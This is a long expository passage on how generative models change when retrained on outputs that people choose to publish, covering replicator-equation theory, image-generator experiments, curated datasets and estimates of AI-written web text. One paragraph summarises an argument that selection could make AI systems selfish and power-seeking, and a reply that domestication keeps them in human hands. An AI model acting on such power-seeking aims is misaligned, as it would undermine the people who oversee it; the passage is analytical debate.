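Learners can also cause such trends. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analysed chains in which each person learns a language from the previous person's sentences and then produces sentences for the next. Suppose learners mistake the first of two languages for the second 1% of the time, and the second for the first 10% of the time. In the long run, the chance that a learner speaks the first language is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01), or 91%, whichever language the chain began with. The first language predominates because it is easier to pass on, even though nobody prefers it.

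Bayesian learners combine the evidence with a prior, which is how probable they consider each language before hearing any evidence. If each learner in the chain picks a language at random, in proportion to its probability given the evidence, the chain converges to the prior regardless of the first data and of how much data each learner gets. If each learner always picks the most probable language, the outcome also depends on the amount of data, and the chain can exaggerate the prior. Psychologists use such chains to find out what people assume in advance, and *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) describes the same technique for language models, with subjects such as proportions and everyday quantities.

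Florencia Reali and Griffiths extended this work in 2009 to words that compete for the same meaning. They found that people's tendency to make usage more regular is weak in a single learner but can produce regular language over many generations. Guo, Wu and Yiu built on such studies in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), an experiment with two language models of about 7 billion parameters. In each of ten generations, they fine-tuned the original base version of each model on 50,000 passages written by the previous generation, so the learner's biases stayed the same throughout.

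One measure was how consistently the form of a sentence follows its meaning. Without any filter, the score rose to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. When the process started from artificial text that was already perfectly regular, the score rose only from 0.52 to 0.54 before falling to 0.33, so the early rise was not simply the removal of irregularities in the original text. Two other versions kept 70% of the passages, chosen either at random or by how well a larger model could summarise them and answer questions about them, and how consistent it found them. Only the second method sustained the score.

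A language model did the choosing here, and human users may value other things. But the random filter is a useful control because it discards as much text as the model's filter, regardless of content. A study of the publication loop would need a similar control to separate the effects of human choice from what the models tend to produce anyway.

### Selection without a plan

Charles Darwin introduced natural selection by first discussing how farmers and pigeon fanciers select animals. In methodical selection, a breeder has a goal, such as a larger cow, and chooses parents to reach it. In unconscious selection, people keep the best individuals, and the breed changes without anyone intending it. Darwin's example was an owner of pointers (a kind of hunting dog) who gets the best dogs he can and later breeds from the best of his own.

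Publishing usually resembles what Darwin called unconscious selection. A user who posts the funniest butterfly picture wants to amuse friends, and has probably never thought about the training of later models. A developer who then filters the collected pictures for quality is selecting methodically, as are saboteurs, though with a different goal. Unlike the owner of pointers, who decided which of his dogs had puppies, the user has no say in whether a crawler collects the picture.

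Darwin also wrote that "Man can act only on external and visible characters", a limit that applies to both kinds of selection. Malformed hands in AI outputs are visible in this sense, but wrong dates usually are not.

Boudry and Friederich use Darwin's distinction to answer Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who argued in 2023 that natural selection would make advanced AI systems selfish and hungry for power. They accept that Lewontin's conditions apply to AI, but note that the same conditions apply to spaniels, which people have bred to be gentle. Blind selection, in which nobody decides who reproduces, usually produces selfishness. Under domestication, humans decide, and the outcome depends on what they want. So far AI systems are domesticated, because people decide which models to build, release and replace. Domesticated systems can still be dangerous, as people have also bred dogs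 to fight.

Their argument is about whole models, and people have less control over the traits that spread through published outputs. Boudry and Friederich discuss a similar case in human culture, where songs, rituals and rumours evolve fairly blindly while people copy them without much thought, and become domesticated once people start to guide their traditions deliberately. Publication falls between the two, because someone picks each output on purpose but nobody chooses the combined effect of millions of picks on the next model. Biologists often call the house cat only partly domesticated for a similar reason, since people feed cats and keep the ones they like, but most cats find their own mates. The process would be even blinder if programs posted outputs automatically and other programs collected them. The most common traits would then be those the software happened to copy most, whether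 or not anybody liked them.

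## The mathematics of retraining on chosen outputs

Kimura's formula and the breeder's equation both start from a measured advantage. Ferbach and colleagues, in a paper presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, started a step earlier, with how a person chooses among a few outputs. They then calculated what happens when each new model learns from many such choices. Much of the later theory about the publication loop extends their mathematical model.

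### Choosing one output from K

Suppose an image generator draws butterflies as photographs, watercolours or cartoons, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. It produces K pictures independently of one another, and a user publishes one of them. Each picture x has a reward, r(x), a number for how strongly users prefer it. The probability that the user chooses picture x_k is

e^r(x_k) / [e^r(x_1) + … + e^r(x_K)]

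Psychologists know this as Luce's choice rule. For two options it is the Bradley–Terry model, which is closely related to the system used to rate chess players. Only differences in reward matter, because adding the same number to every reward doesn't change any of the probabilities.

The fitness of x is w(x) = e^r(x). Suppose photographs have a fitness of 1, watercolours 2 and cartoons 4. If the four pictures on offer are two photographs, a watercolour and a cartoon, the user publishes the cartoon with probability 4/(1 + 1 + 2 + 4), or one half. Multiplying all the rewards by a large number would make users choose cartoons more consistently.

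The next model then learns from a very large number of published pictures and reproduces their proportions exactly. Ferbach and colleagues showed that the share of each output changes as follows:

p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) · E[K·w(x) / (w(x) + w(x_1) + … + w(x_{K−1}))]

E denotes the average over possible sets of K − 1 rival outputs, all drawn from the current model. The fraction without the K is the chance that x is chosen over those rivals, and the K appears because x could be in any of the K positions. The whole factor exceeds 1 for outputs that are chosen more often than a typical output.

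This factor cannot exceed K, because an output can at most win every comparison it appears in. Users who see only two pictures therefore cannot change the model much in one generation. In the butterfly example, cartoons rise from 10% to 15% when users choose between two pictures, and to 19% when they choose among four.

### The replicator equation

The formula becomes much simpler when K is large. By the law of large numbers, the sum in the denominator is then close to K times the average fitness of the model's outputs, which we can write as w̄_t. The K cancels, and what remains is

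p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) · w(x) / w̄_t

Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) call this a "tilt-and-renormalize" update in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*. The update multiplies each share by its fitness, then divides by the average fitness so that the shares add up to 1 again. They also show that, for outputs close to the best, the error of this approximation shrinks at least as fast as √(ln K / K), which is rather slow. No user compares hundreds of pictures, so the simple formula overestimates the speed of selection. It gives cartoons a 27% share after one generation, compared with 19% when users choose among four pictures.

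Under Luce's rule, users don't always choose the best picture, even when K is large. A thousand pictures include about 700 photographs, and users choose a photograph fairly often because there are so many. If users instead always published a cartoon when at least one of their four pictures was a cartoon, cartoons would reach 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, in one generation.

The simplified update is the discrete replicator equation, which biologists use for populations that reproduce in separate generations and game theorists use with strategies in place of organisms. *GERIS* (2026), a paper on filtering mislabelled pictures of licence plates, explains that the probability of playing a strategy equals the proportion of the population that has it. Similarly, the probability that a model draws a cartoon is the proportion of cartoons in its output. *Pruning as Evolution* (2026), which applies the idea to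 competing parts of a neural network, gives the continuous-time version, in which a share grows at a rate equal to its fitness minus the average fitness. Fitness in game theory usually depends on what the rest of the population is doing, but in the basic model of the publication loop, w(x) stays the same however common x becomes.

This makes it possible to calculate the result of any number of generations at once. Each generation multiplies the share of x by e^r(x) and divides all the shares by the same average. After t generations,

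p_t(x) ∝ p_0(x) · e^(t·r(x))

where ∝ means that the right-hand side still has to be divided by its sum over all outputs. The same formula describes the result of a common form of reinforcement learning, as Ferbach and colleagues point out.

The ratio of two shares therefore changes by a constant factor each generation. The ratio of cartoons to photographs quadruples, so even if only one picture in a million were a cartoon at first, cartoons would overtake photographs in the tenth generation. With an advantage of only 5%, this would take about 280 generations. Being rare at the start thus delays a preferred output much less than being only slightly preferred.

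### Three generations of butterflies

The simple update gives these results for the butterfly model:

| Generation | Photographs (w = 1) | Watercolours (w = 2) | Cartoons (w = 4) | Average fitness | Diversity, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.50 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 2.07 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 2.81 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.74 | 3.39 | 0.42 |

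The average fitness starts at 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.5. The share of cartoons then becomes 0.1 × 4/1.5, or 27%. By generation 10, cartoons make up 99.8% of the output.

The share of watercolours rises and then falls, even though people's tastes stay the same. Watercolours have a fitness of 2, which is above the average at the start (1.50) but below it from the first generation on (2.07). A type of output gains share only while its fitness is above the current model's average, and selection keeps raising that average.

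Diversity also rises before it falls. Photographs dominate the first model, so any selection against them initially makes the shares more equal. With three kinds of output, D cannot exceed two thirds, and it comes close to that in generation 1. Someone who measured diversity after only one or two generations might conclude that human choice protects it, but that conclusion would no longer hold by generation 3. The initial rise depends on the starting shares. If cartoons had been the most common kind at the start, D would probably have fallen at once.

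The table also illustrates a theorem that Ronald Fisher published in 1930. The average fitness in the next generation is the sum of p_t(x)·w(x)²/w̄_t over all outputs, which is the average of w² divided by the average of w. Subtracting the old average gives

w̄_{t+1} − w̄_t = (variance of w in generation t) / w̄_t

In generation 0, the average of w² is 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.1 × 16 = 3.1, so the variance is 3.1 − 1.5² = 0.85. Dividing the variance by the average fitness of 1.5 gives 0.57, which is the gain in average fitness from 1.50 to 2.07. The next two gains are 0.74 and 0.58. Selection can raise the average only while outputs differ in fitness, and it eventually removes those differences.

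### Where the process ends

Fisher's equation holds exactly only for the large-K update. For a choice among any number of outputs, Ferbach and colleagues proved a similar inequality, their Lemma 2.2:

w̄_{t+1} ≥ w̄_t + [(K − 1)/K] · (variance of w in generation t) / w_max

Here w_max is the highest fitness of any output the first model can produce. Average fitness rises in every generation by at least an amount proportional to the variance in fitness, and it converges to w_max as the variance goes to zero. The lemma concerns the average of e^r rather than of r, but this makes little difference in the long run because all the probability ends up near the maximum.

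A single comparison shows why the lemma is true. Suppose a user sees one photograph (w = 1) and one cartoon (w = 4), whose average fitness is 2.5. The user chooses the cartoon four times out of five, so the expected fitness of the published picture is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4, a gain of 0.9 over the average. For any set of K pictures, the gain equals the sum of (w_i − w_j)² over all pairs, divided by K times the sum of the fitnesses. Here that is (4 − 1)²/(2 × 5) = 0.9. The gain is zero when all the pictures are equally fit and positive otherwise. Averaging over all possible sets turns the squared differences into a variance.

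The lemma guarantees a minimum gain, but the actual gain is often larger. With K = 4, the butterflies' average fitness is guaranteed to rise by at least 0.16 in the first generation. The actual rise, calculated over all possible sets of four, is 0.34.

Their Theorem 2.1 describes the final model. Let p_* be the first model restricted to the outputs with the highest reward, with their shares scaled up to add to 1. If the first model gives these outputs a positive probability, then

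KL(p_*‖p_t) → 0

The divergence is −ln of the total share of the best outputs in generation t. In the butterfly example, it falls from 2.30 at the start to 0.31 after three generations and 0.002 after ten.

If several outputs share the highest reward, selection preserves their proportions. Suppose three quarters of the cartoon butterflies are red and the rest are blue, and users like both equally. The final model draws only cartoons, still with three red ones for every blue one. Theorem 2.1 therefore implies that the model ends up repeating a single picture only if users prefer that picture to all the others, though even a slight preference is enough.

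The theorem also implies that selection alone cannot give the final model any output that the first model could not already produce. An oil painting of a butterfly might have a fitness of 100, but if the first model never paints in oils, the painting's share of outputs is zero, and multiplying zero by 100 in every generation leaves it at zero. *Pruning as Evolution* similarly notes that extinction is effectively permanent unless mutation brings the lost variant back.

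Retraining on chosen outputs can still make a great difference to users. If a model draws correct hands once in a thousand attempts and its successor does so nearly every time, most people would say that the successor has learned something. But somebody has to come across the rare success first. If an output occurs once in a million attempts, the chance of finding even one example among 10,000 pictures is about 1%. Such an output is within reach under the theorem because the theorem assumes unlimited samples.

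Real networks also produce some outputs that were absent from their training data, as Gilestro's small networks did, and these act as mutations. If people like one and publish it, later models can learn it, and many such steps could lead well beyond the first model. The new outputs come from how networks generalise, which the theorem leaves out by assuming that each model copies the published proportions exactly.

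### Adding reference data

Most training sets contain much more than chosen AI outputs. Let s be the share of chosen synthetic data in each training set, and let the rest be reference data with the distribution p_ref. Each generation of the model is then a mixture:

p_{t+1}(x) = (1 − s) · p_ref(x) + s · (share of x among the chosen outputs)

Ferbach and colleagues proved two results about this mixture for a loop that starts from the reference distribution. Their Theorem 2.3 guarantees that the average fitness in every later generation exceeds that of the reference data by at least

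s(1 − s)² · [(K − 1)/K] · (variance of w in the reference data) / w_max

For the butterflies, with K = 4 and s = 0.2, this is only 0.02. It shows that choosing still has some effect when four fifths of the data are fixed, but gives little indication of its size.

Theorem 2.4 limits how far the model can move away from the reference data:

KL(p_t‖p_ref) ≤ ln[(1 − s)/(1 − sK)], provided that s < 1/K

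The proof uses the fact that a choice among K outputs can multiply an output's share by at most K. Suppose that in some generation no output exceeds m times its reference share. Then in the next generation, no output can exceed (1 − s) + sKm times its reference share. If sK is below 1, this bound never grows beyond (1 − s)/(1 − sK). If sK is 1 or more, the bound can keep growing, and the proof no longer applies.

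With four options, as in Midjourney, the bound holds only if chosen outputs make up less than a quarter of the training data. If they make up 10%, no output can exceed 1.5 times its reference share, and the divergence is at most 0.41. At 20%, the limits are 4 times and 1.39, and at 24% they are 19 times and 2.94. When users see more options, chosen outputs must make up less of the data for the bound to hold, because a choice among 20 can distort the data more than a choice among four.

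Beyond a quarter, the theorem gives no bound, but the model does not necessarily diverge. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) addresses convergence for mixed data, which Ferbach and colleagues had left open. Zhao and colleagues proved that the loop converges to the same end point from any starting model if s is below 1/K. For the large-K limit, they proved convergence with any positive share of reference data, under some additional assumptions.

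It is easy to calculate this end point for large K. At the end point, p_{t+1} equals p_t, and solving the mixture equation gives

p(x) = p_ref(x) · (1 − s)·w̄ / (w̄ − s·w(x))

where w̄ is the average fitness at the end point, set so that the shares add up to 1. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, derived this formula for the case where preferences stay fixed. The butterfly model ends up as follows, with its original proportions as reference data:

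| Share of chosen outputs, s | Photographs | Watercolours | Cartoons | Average fitness | Diversity, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.50 | 0.46 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 1.67 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 2.31 | 0.63 |
| 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 3.29 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4.00 | 0 |

With half the data from outside the loop, cartoons settle at 38% instead of taking over, and the KL divergence from the reference data is only 0.28. No kind of image can fall below 1 − s times its reference share, because the reference data alone supply that much. A kind ends up above its reference share only if its fitness exceeds the final average. At s = 0.8, watercolours fall to 8%, although users prefer them to photographs, because the spread of cartoons has raised the average fitness to 3.29.

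Reference data also make the outcome less sensitive to small changes in taste. Zhao and colleagues proved that without such data, the end point is unstable under small changes in rewards. In a closed loop, two equally common styles that users like equally stay at 50% each, but if one becomes 0.1% fitter, it eventually takes over completely. If half the data come from outside the loop, and both styles are equally common there, the same change moves the favoured style from 50% to about 50.03%. Very weak preferences can therefore decide what a closed loop eventually produces, but they have almost no effect on a loop that receives plenty of outside data each generation. Kimura's formula, too, applies to a closed loop.

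### Experiments with small pictures

Ferbach and colleagues first tested the theory on simple simulated data. In one simulation, a small diffusion model learned points from eight separate clusters. The reward was constant within a distance of 1 from the centre of one cluster and fell with distance beyond that. After five rounds of pairwise choices, the model had concentrated on the region of constant reward. When half of each training set was real data, the other clusters remained and the favoured one became denser, as the theory predicts.

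They then used CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs that Turgeman and Tirer also used. It has ten equally sized classes, including aeroplanes, cats, frogs and ships. They trained the first generator on the set's 50,000 training images. In every round, the current generator produced 50,000 images, the choice rule selected 2,500 of them, and the generator trained on those. They used a 92% accurate classifier (a network that recognises what a picture shows) in place of a human chooser.

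In the first run, the reward was five times the classifier's probability that the image showed an aeroplane. An unmistakable aeroplane therefore had a fitness of e⁵, or about 148, compared with 1 for an unmistakable frog. Over ten rounds, aeroplanes came to dominate the output and the average reward rose steadily.

This run confirms that the mechanism works in a real generator, but the classifier compared pictures of different subjects, while people usually choose among pictures of the same subject. A Midjourney user who picks one of several butterfly pictures can affect how later models draw butterflies, but does not directly make butterflies more common than aeroplanes. People make a comparison like the classifier's only when they decide which of their results are worth posting.

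The second run used a reward of 15 times the classifier's confidence in its best guess, whatever the guess was, so a clear frog scored as well as a clear ship. The average reward again rose, but the shares of the ten classes drifted further apart, evidently because the classifier was surer about some classes than others. Suppose its confidence is typically 0.99 for ships and 0.95 for cats. The rewards then differ by 0.6, so the ratio of ships to cats grows by a factor of e^0.6, or 1.8, per round, and by a factor of 20 after five rounds. Ships would spread because the classifier is more confident about them, even though nobody chose the reward to favor them. Ferbach and colleagues repeated this run twice more with similar results.

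Human choice may have the same kind of side effect. If users consistently publish the sharpest picture, and a model draws sharper landscapes than portraits, landscapes may become a larger share of published pictures even though no user prefers them.

Precision, roughly the proportion of generated images that resemble real ones, rose in these runs. But the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the collection of generated images with the real collection, became much worse. Ferbach and colleagues attribute this mostly to the unequal class shares. Individual images can therefore look more realistic while the collection becomes less like the real one, and someone who judges a model one image at a time would see only the improvement.

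The last run kept the confidence reward but mixed the chosen images with real ones, so a third of the training data was synthetic. The ten classes stayed roughly equal, the FID changed much less, and the average reward still rose before levelling off. One generated image in twenty was kept. If each was chosen from a set of 20, Theorem 2.4 would guarantee stability only for synthetic shares below 5%, so the loop remained stable well outside that range.

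Wei and colleagues ran similar experiments in 2026 and let the chooser's preferences drift slightly towards whatever the model produced. When the chooser initially preferred aeroplanes and the training sets contained no real images, aeroplanes rose from about 10% of the output to over 95% by round 20. When the chooser initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate instead. In both cases, the class shares stayed nearly equal when real images made up 90% of each training set.

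The paper's results allow a rough check of the end-point formula. In one test, users preferred aeroplanes and half of the data was real. The paper reports final shares of between 5.9% and 7.7% each for frogs, horses, ships and trucks. With fixed preferences of the same strength, the formula gives 5.0% for each of them and about 55% for aeroplanes. With 80% real data, the four classes ended between 9.7% and 11.3%, compared with 8.0% from the formula. Selection was thus somewhat weaker in both tests than the formula predicts. A likely reason is that 1,000 training steps per round were too few for the generator to match the chosen images fully.

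The choice of reference data can matter as much as the amount. Wei and colleagues also looked for the cheapest way to keep each of those four classes above 8%, assuming that real images of them cost much more to collect than images of aeroplanes. They met this target with only 33% real data by collecting more images of the threatened classes. An evenly mixed set with 50% real data cost slightly less but missed the target, and one with 80% met it at about one and a half times the cost.

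### Idealisations

The theory assumes that each model fits its data perfectly. Falahati and colleagues state explicitly that the model can represent any distribution and that training always finds the best fit. If a real model moves only part of the way from its old distribution towards the published one, Fisher's equation gives the selection differential for fitness, S, as the variance of w divided by its average, and the breeder's equation gives the gain as the heritability, h², times S. With a heritability of 0.2, the average fitness of the butterflies would rise by 0.11 in the first generation instead of 0.57.

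The theory also assumes that each training set replaces the previous one or mixes new choices with a fixed reference distribution. On the web, however, published outputs accumulate. Suppose every generation adds a batch of the same size to a growing pool, and the next model learns from the whole pool. The batch of generation t then makes up about 1/t of the pool, so for weak preferences, the total effect of selection grows like 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which is roughly the logarithm of the number of generations. Selection would need about 30 generations to have the effect it has in three under replacement, and over 30,000 to match ten generations of replacement. The end point stays the same, but reaching it may take too many generations to matter. Accumulation protects against model collapse, but it also slows the beneficial effects of selection. The slowdown is smaller if people publish more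 in each generation than in the one before.

Another assumption is that samples are unlimited, which removes drift. With finite samples, retraining can lose the best outputs by chance before selection makes them common, and it then converges to the best of those that remain.

Ferbach and colleagues' main results also depend on fixed preferences, an assumption that Falahati and colleagues relax by mixing two reward functions and Wei and colleagues by letting preferences change. Finally, Ferbach and colleagues consider only one model, which learns from its own users' choices. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* tests two image generators trained on CIFAR-10, one for users who preferred warm colours and the other for users who preferred cool ones. Half of each training set was real images and half was chosen synthetic images, some from the other generator. The warm generator then received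 2,000 additional chosen images per round.

When at most 30% of the warm generator's synthetic data came from the other model, the additional images made its output warmer, as the single-model theory predicts. With a larger share, they made its output less warm, because many of them were produced by the other model or picked by its users. The paper also gives a mathematical example in which a captioning model and an image model learn from each other. The chosen data push the captioning model in the right direction at first but leave it worse off once both models have settled. The proof that average reward rises in every generation therefore does not apply to a web where models learn from one another's published outputs, unless their users want much the same things.

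## How much human choice reaches the training data

A few public datasets confirm the argument's first two premises in some cases: people choose among outputs, and later models train on what they chose. It is much harder to tell how common such cases are, partly because developers now disclose less about their training data.

### Datasets with a record of human choice

*JourneyDB* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2023), a collection of pictures that Midjourney users chose to enlarge, is the clearest example. Its 4,692,751 pictures come from the chat history of Midjourney's public Discord channel, where users typed their prompts and picked their pictures. The pictures were made from about 1.73 million different prompts, an average of 2.7 per prompt, so some users must have enlarged several of their four options or used the same prompt more than once. Enlarging several options weakens selection, since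 a user who keeps three pictures out of four rejects only one.

Sun and colleagues made the dataset to test how well models understand generated pictures, for example by having them guess the prompt from the picture. Anyone can also use it to train an image generator, but the dataset alone doesn't show how many developers have done so.

In another case, people's ratings of pictures influenced a training set that did not include most of those pictures. Biderman's *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions* describes a collection of over 238,000 AI images, to which users gave more than 176,000 ratings from 1 to 10. LAION, a nonprofit that publishes open datasets, used these ratings to train a small model that predicts how much people will like a picture. *LAION-Aesthetics*, by LAION's founder Schuhmann (2022), reports that the first version of this model learned from only 5,000 of the ratings. The second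 learned from 176,000, along with ratings of about 250,000 photographs from a competition website and 15,000 logos. LAION then scored 2.37 billion web pictures with English captions. About a quarter of them, 600 million, scored at least 5, and the first version of Stable Diffusion trained on those.

The people who rated AI images in 2022 therefore influenced a later model. Most pictures on the web at that time were made by people, so the ratings mainly affected which photographs and paintings the model learned from. In the terms of the theory, the raters' preferences changed the reference data.

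Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, found that only 294 people supplied the Simulacra ratings and that the 50 most active gave 87.4% of them. Schuhmann compared several candidate predictors by looking at how they ranked pictures, and chose one that was slightly less accurate than some others.

Taylor and colleagues applied the predictor to 81,444 works of art and found that it gave higher scores to realistic landscapes, cityscapes and portraits. Of 214 pictures by Édouard Cortès, a French painter of city streets, 208 scored at least 6.5, a common cut-off for high-quality images. Only one of 762 pictures by Picasso and none of 479 by Dalí reached that score, although more than half of the Dalí pictures would have passed the lower cut-off of 5 used for Stable Diffusion. A few people's consistent preference can thus have a large effect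 if a developer applies it automatically to billions of pictures.

Ferbach and colleagues cite JourneyDB and LAION-Aesthetics as strong evidence that people have curated much of the synthetic data on the web. The two datasets show that such curation happens, but neither is a representative sample of the web. More recent practice is hard to check. Taylor and colleagues note that the documentation of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, released in 2024, mentions "synthetic data and filtered publicly available data" but doesn't name its other sources.

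### AI images in a stock library

In April 2024, Bloomberg's *Adobe’s ‘Ethical’ AI Firefly Used Rivals’ AI Images for Training* reported that Adobe had trained its image generator Firefly partly on AI images, including some made with competitors' systems. Adobe had advertised Firefly as commercially safe because it learned mainly from Adobe Stock, where contributors sell pictures. Many contributors had uploaded pictures made with Midjourney and similar systems. Shibu's *Adobe's Firefly Image Generator Was Partially Trained on AI Images From Midjourney* reports that 57 million pictures in the library, or 14%, were labeled as AI images, and that AI images made up about 5% of Firefly's training data. An Adobe employee quoted by iMore wrote that the company had "decided to include this content".

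Contributors presumably uploaded the pictures they expected to sell, which is a form of selection. Adobe then checked them. The Decoder's *Adobe trained its AI image generator on Midjourney images, but it's complicated* reports that the company described this check as a search for copyrighted content, trademarks, characters, logos and artists' names. These legal concerns have little to do with how good a picture is.

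The contributors' own selection may have weakened as uploads increased. PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025) reports counts by Robert Kneschke, who writes a blog about stock photography. He found 8.5 million AI images in May 2023 and 313 million in April 2025, compared with 342 million photographs. In early 2025, Adobe accepted more than 29 million AI images a month, or about eleven per second. (Adobe disputes Kneschke's figure for the AI share.)

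Many contributors complained that Adobe was rejecting their pictures as too similar to others in the library. This suggests that people were uploading many variations of the same picture instead of picking the best one, although the similar pictures could also have come from different contributors. In May 2025, Adobe introduced upload limits that depend partly on a contributor's past sales, which gives buyers some influence over who can upload the most.

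Adobe (2025) says that it trains Firefly only on licensed content, such as Adobe Stock, and on public-domain material. Under that description, the training set could still include AI-generated images from Adobe Stock.

### The machine-written share of the web

Most training text for language models comes from the open web, where nobody records how a page was written. Researchers therefore rely on AI detectors, which look for statistical patterns typical of language models. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, ran a detector on 10,000 English-language pages that Common Crawl archived in July 2026. The detector flagged 10% of them as written or substantially edited by AI.

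Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analysed 5.1 million pages in many languages, archived between 2019 and 2026. They estimated that 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and 33% of those in English only. The two studies also report shares by type of domain:

| Pages | Bestvater and colleagues, English pages, early 2026 | Visokay and colleagues, all languages, August 2026 |
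|---|---|---|
| .com | 9.4% | 29.5% |
| .org | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| .edu | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| .gov | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The studies give the same ranking, but their estimates differ by a factor of three or more. Both used the detector Open Pangram. The Pew study reports the share of pages that Open Pangram flagged, while Visokay and colleagues added a second detector for English, corrected for false positives and false negatives, and left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text.

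If a detector flags a fraction a of AI pages and a fraction b of human ones, and AI pages make up a share P of the total, the flagged share is

a·P + b·(1 − P)

The Pew study's detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, so b is roughly 0.01. For a true share of 33% to produce a flagged share of 10%, a would have to be about 0.28, meaning the detector would miss over 70% of AI pages. Missed pages alone probably don't explain the gap. AI had probably written or edited between a tenth and a third of English pages by the summer of 2026.

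Signs of AI are more common in newer pages. The Pew study found them in 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but only 10–15% of pages carry a date, and the Pew Research Center warns that these are not a random subset. According to Visokay and colleagues, the AI share of all pages rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025 and has risen by 8.1 points a year since then.

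About four fifths of the increase came from the least connected 99% of domains, which include the sites of a Louisville dog-walking service and a French roofing contractor. In August 2026, AI pages made up 27.5% of pages on the least connected sites and 11.6% on the most connected, which include WordPress.org and the Internet Archive. Developers who favour well-connected sites would therefore collect less AI text than the overall figure suggests.

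### Posting without choosing

These percentages don't measure how much selection took place. A detector analyzes only the published text, which looks the same whether it was the first draft or the best of ten. To measure selection directly, researchers would also need the rejected drafts, most of which are in the private records of users and AI companies.

Survey data provide some indirect evidence. Adobe's *87 Percent of Creators Say Creative AI Is Growing Their Business* (2026) surveyed more than 16,000 creators, of whom 85% said the final creative decision should always be theirs. Agile Brand Guide's *87% of AI-Using Creators Say the Technology Is Accelerating Business Growth* adds that 57% typically had to edit AI outputs moderately or extensively before sharing them. Editing can matter more than choosing, because an edit can add something the model would not have produced. But these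 are self-reports from people who consider themselves creators, collected by a company that sells them AI tools. They are little evidence about people who let a program fill a website.

The share of people who choose carefully is a poor guide to the share of posts that someone chose, because a few people who publish everything can outweigh many careful ones. If nine users each publish one picture they selected, and a tenth publishes all 100 that a model produced, 92% of the published pictures are unselected.

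The amount of selection probably also depends on the medium. A user can compare four pictures in seconds, at least for visible flaws. Comparing ten drafts of an article requires reading all ten, and many people will settle for the first acceptable one. Someone who runs a site that publishes thousands of pages for advertising revenue has little reason to read any of them.

Code is the most favourable case. Programmers usually run a program before publishing it, and on larger projects another person reviews it and it must pass automatic tests. This selection depends on both how the program looks and whether it works, although it misses errors that nobody tested for. However, much code ends up online without tests or review.

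### How unselected posts weaken selection

Suppose a model produces two kinds of output equally often, and people are twice as likely to pick the first. If people choose every post, the first kind makes up two thirds of what they publish, so its share is multiplied by 1.33 and the other's by 0.67. Now suppose that nine tenths of posts are unselected, which means that they have the same equal mix as the model's output. The first kind's share is then

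0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 2/3 = 0.517

The shares are multiplied by only about 1.03 and 0.97. In general, if a fraction u of posts is unselected, each share is multiplied by

u + (1 − u)·w/w̄

where w/w̄ is the factor from the large-K update. If each model trains only on posts from the previous generation, the effect over time is as follows:

| Unselected posts | First kind's share multiplied by | Second kind's share multiplied by | Generations until the first kind exceeds 90% |
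|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.33 | 0.67 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.17 | 0.83 | 7 |
| 90% | 1.03 | 0.97 | 38 |
| 99% | 1.003 | 0.997 | about 380 |

Unselected AI posts slow selection without changing its end result. Human-made reference data also limits how far selection can go, as in the butterfly example. If the other nine tenths of the data were human work with a fixed, equal mix of the two kinds, the first kind would never exceed about 52%.

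An estimated 24% of web pages contain AI text, and we treat the remaining 76% as human work with an equal mix of the two kinds. With a two-to-one preference, the preferred kind would eventually settle at about 55% if people had chosen every AI page, and at 50.5% if they had chosen only a tenth of them. Even a preference this strong would then make little difference to a model trained on the web as a whole.

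The effect can be much larger for particular subjects. There are presumably few photographs of butterflies going to the bathroom, so a model may learn to draw this scene largely from AI pictures that people chose to post. The effect can also be larger if a developer adds a dataset like JourneyDB, in which every picture is a chosen AI output, and weights it heavily.

### The developer as a second selector

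Developers rarely train on unfiltered web text. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) documented the whole process of building FineWeb, a public collection of English text from 96 Common Crawl archives. They first removed adult sites, pages in other languages and very repetitive text, which left about 36 trillion tokens. Removing near-duplicates within each archive reduced this to 20 trillion. Further rules, such as one against pages where few lines end in punctuation, brought it down to 15 trillion.

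They also made a smaller version, FineWeb-Edu. The language model Llama 3 rated 460,000 pages for educational value from 0 to 5, and they trained a small classifier to predict its ratings. Keeping only pages that the classifier scored at least 3 left 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of FineWeb. A test model trained on this version scored 57% on ARC, a test of school science questions, compared with 46% for one trained on FineWeb. The classifier favoured education and history over entertainment and travel, so a page that people shared because it was funny would probably have been removed.

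Filters can also pass on human choices. GPT-2's training set consisted of web pages linked from Reddit posts with at least 3 karma, a score based on users' votes. For GPT-3, OpenAI filtered Common Crawl with a classifier trained partly on those pages. Much as with LAION's predictor, one group's choices helped determine what was kept from a far larger collection.

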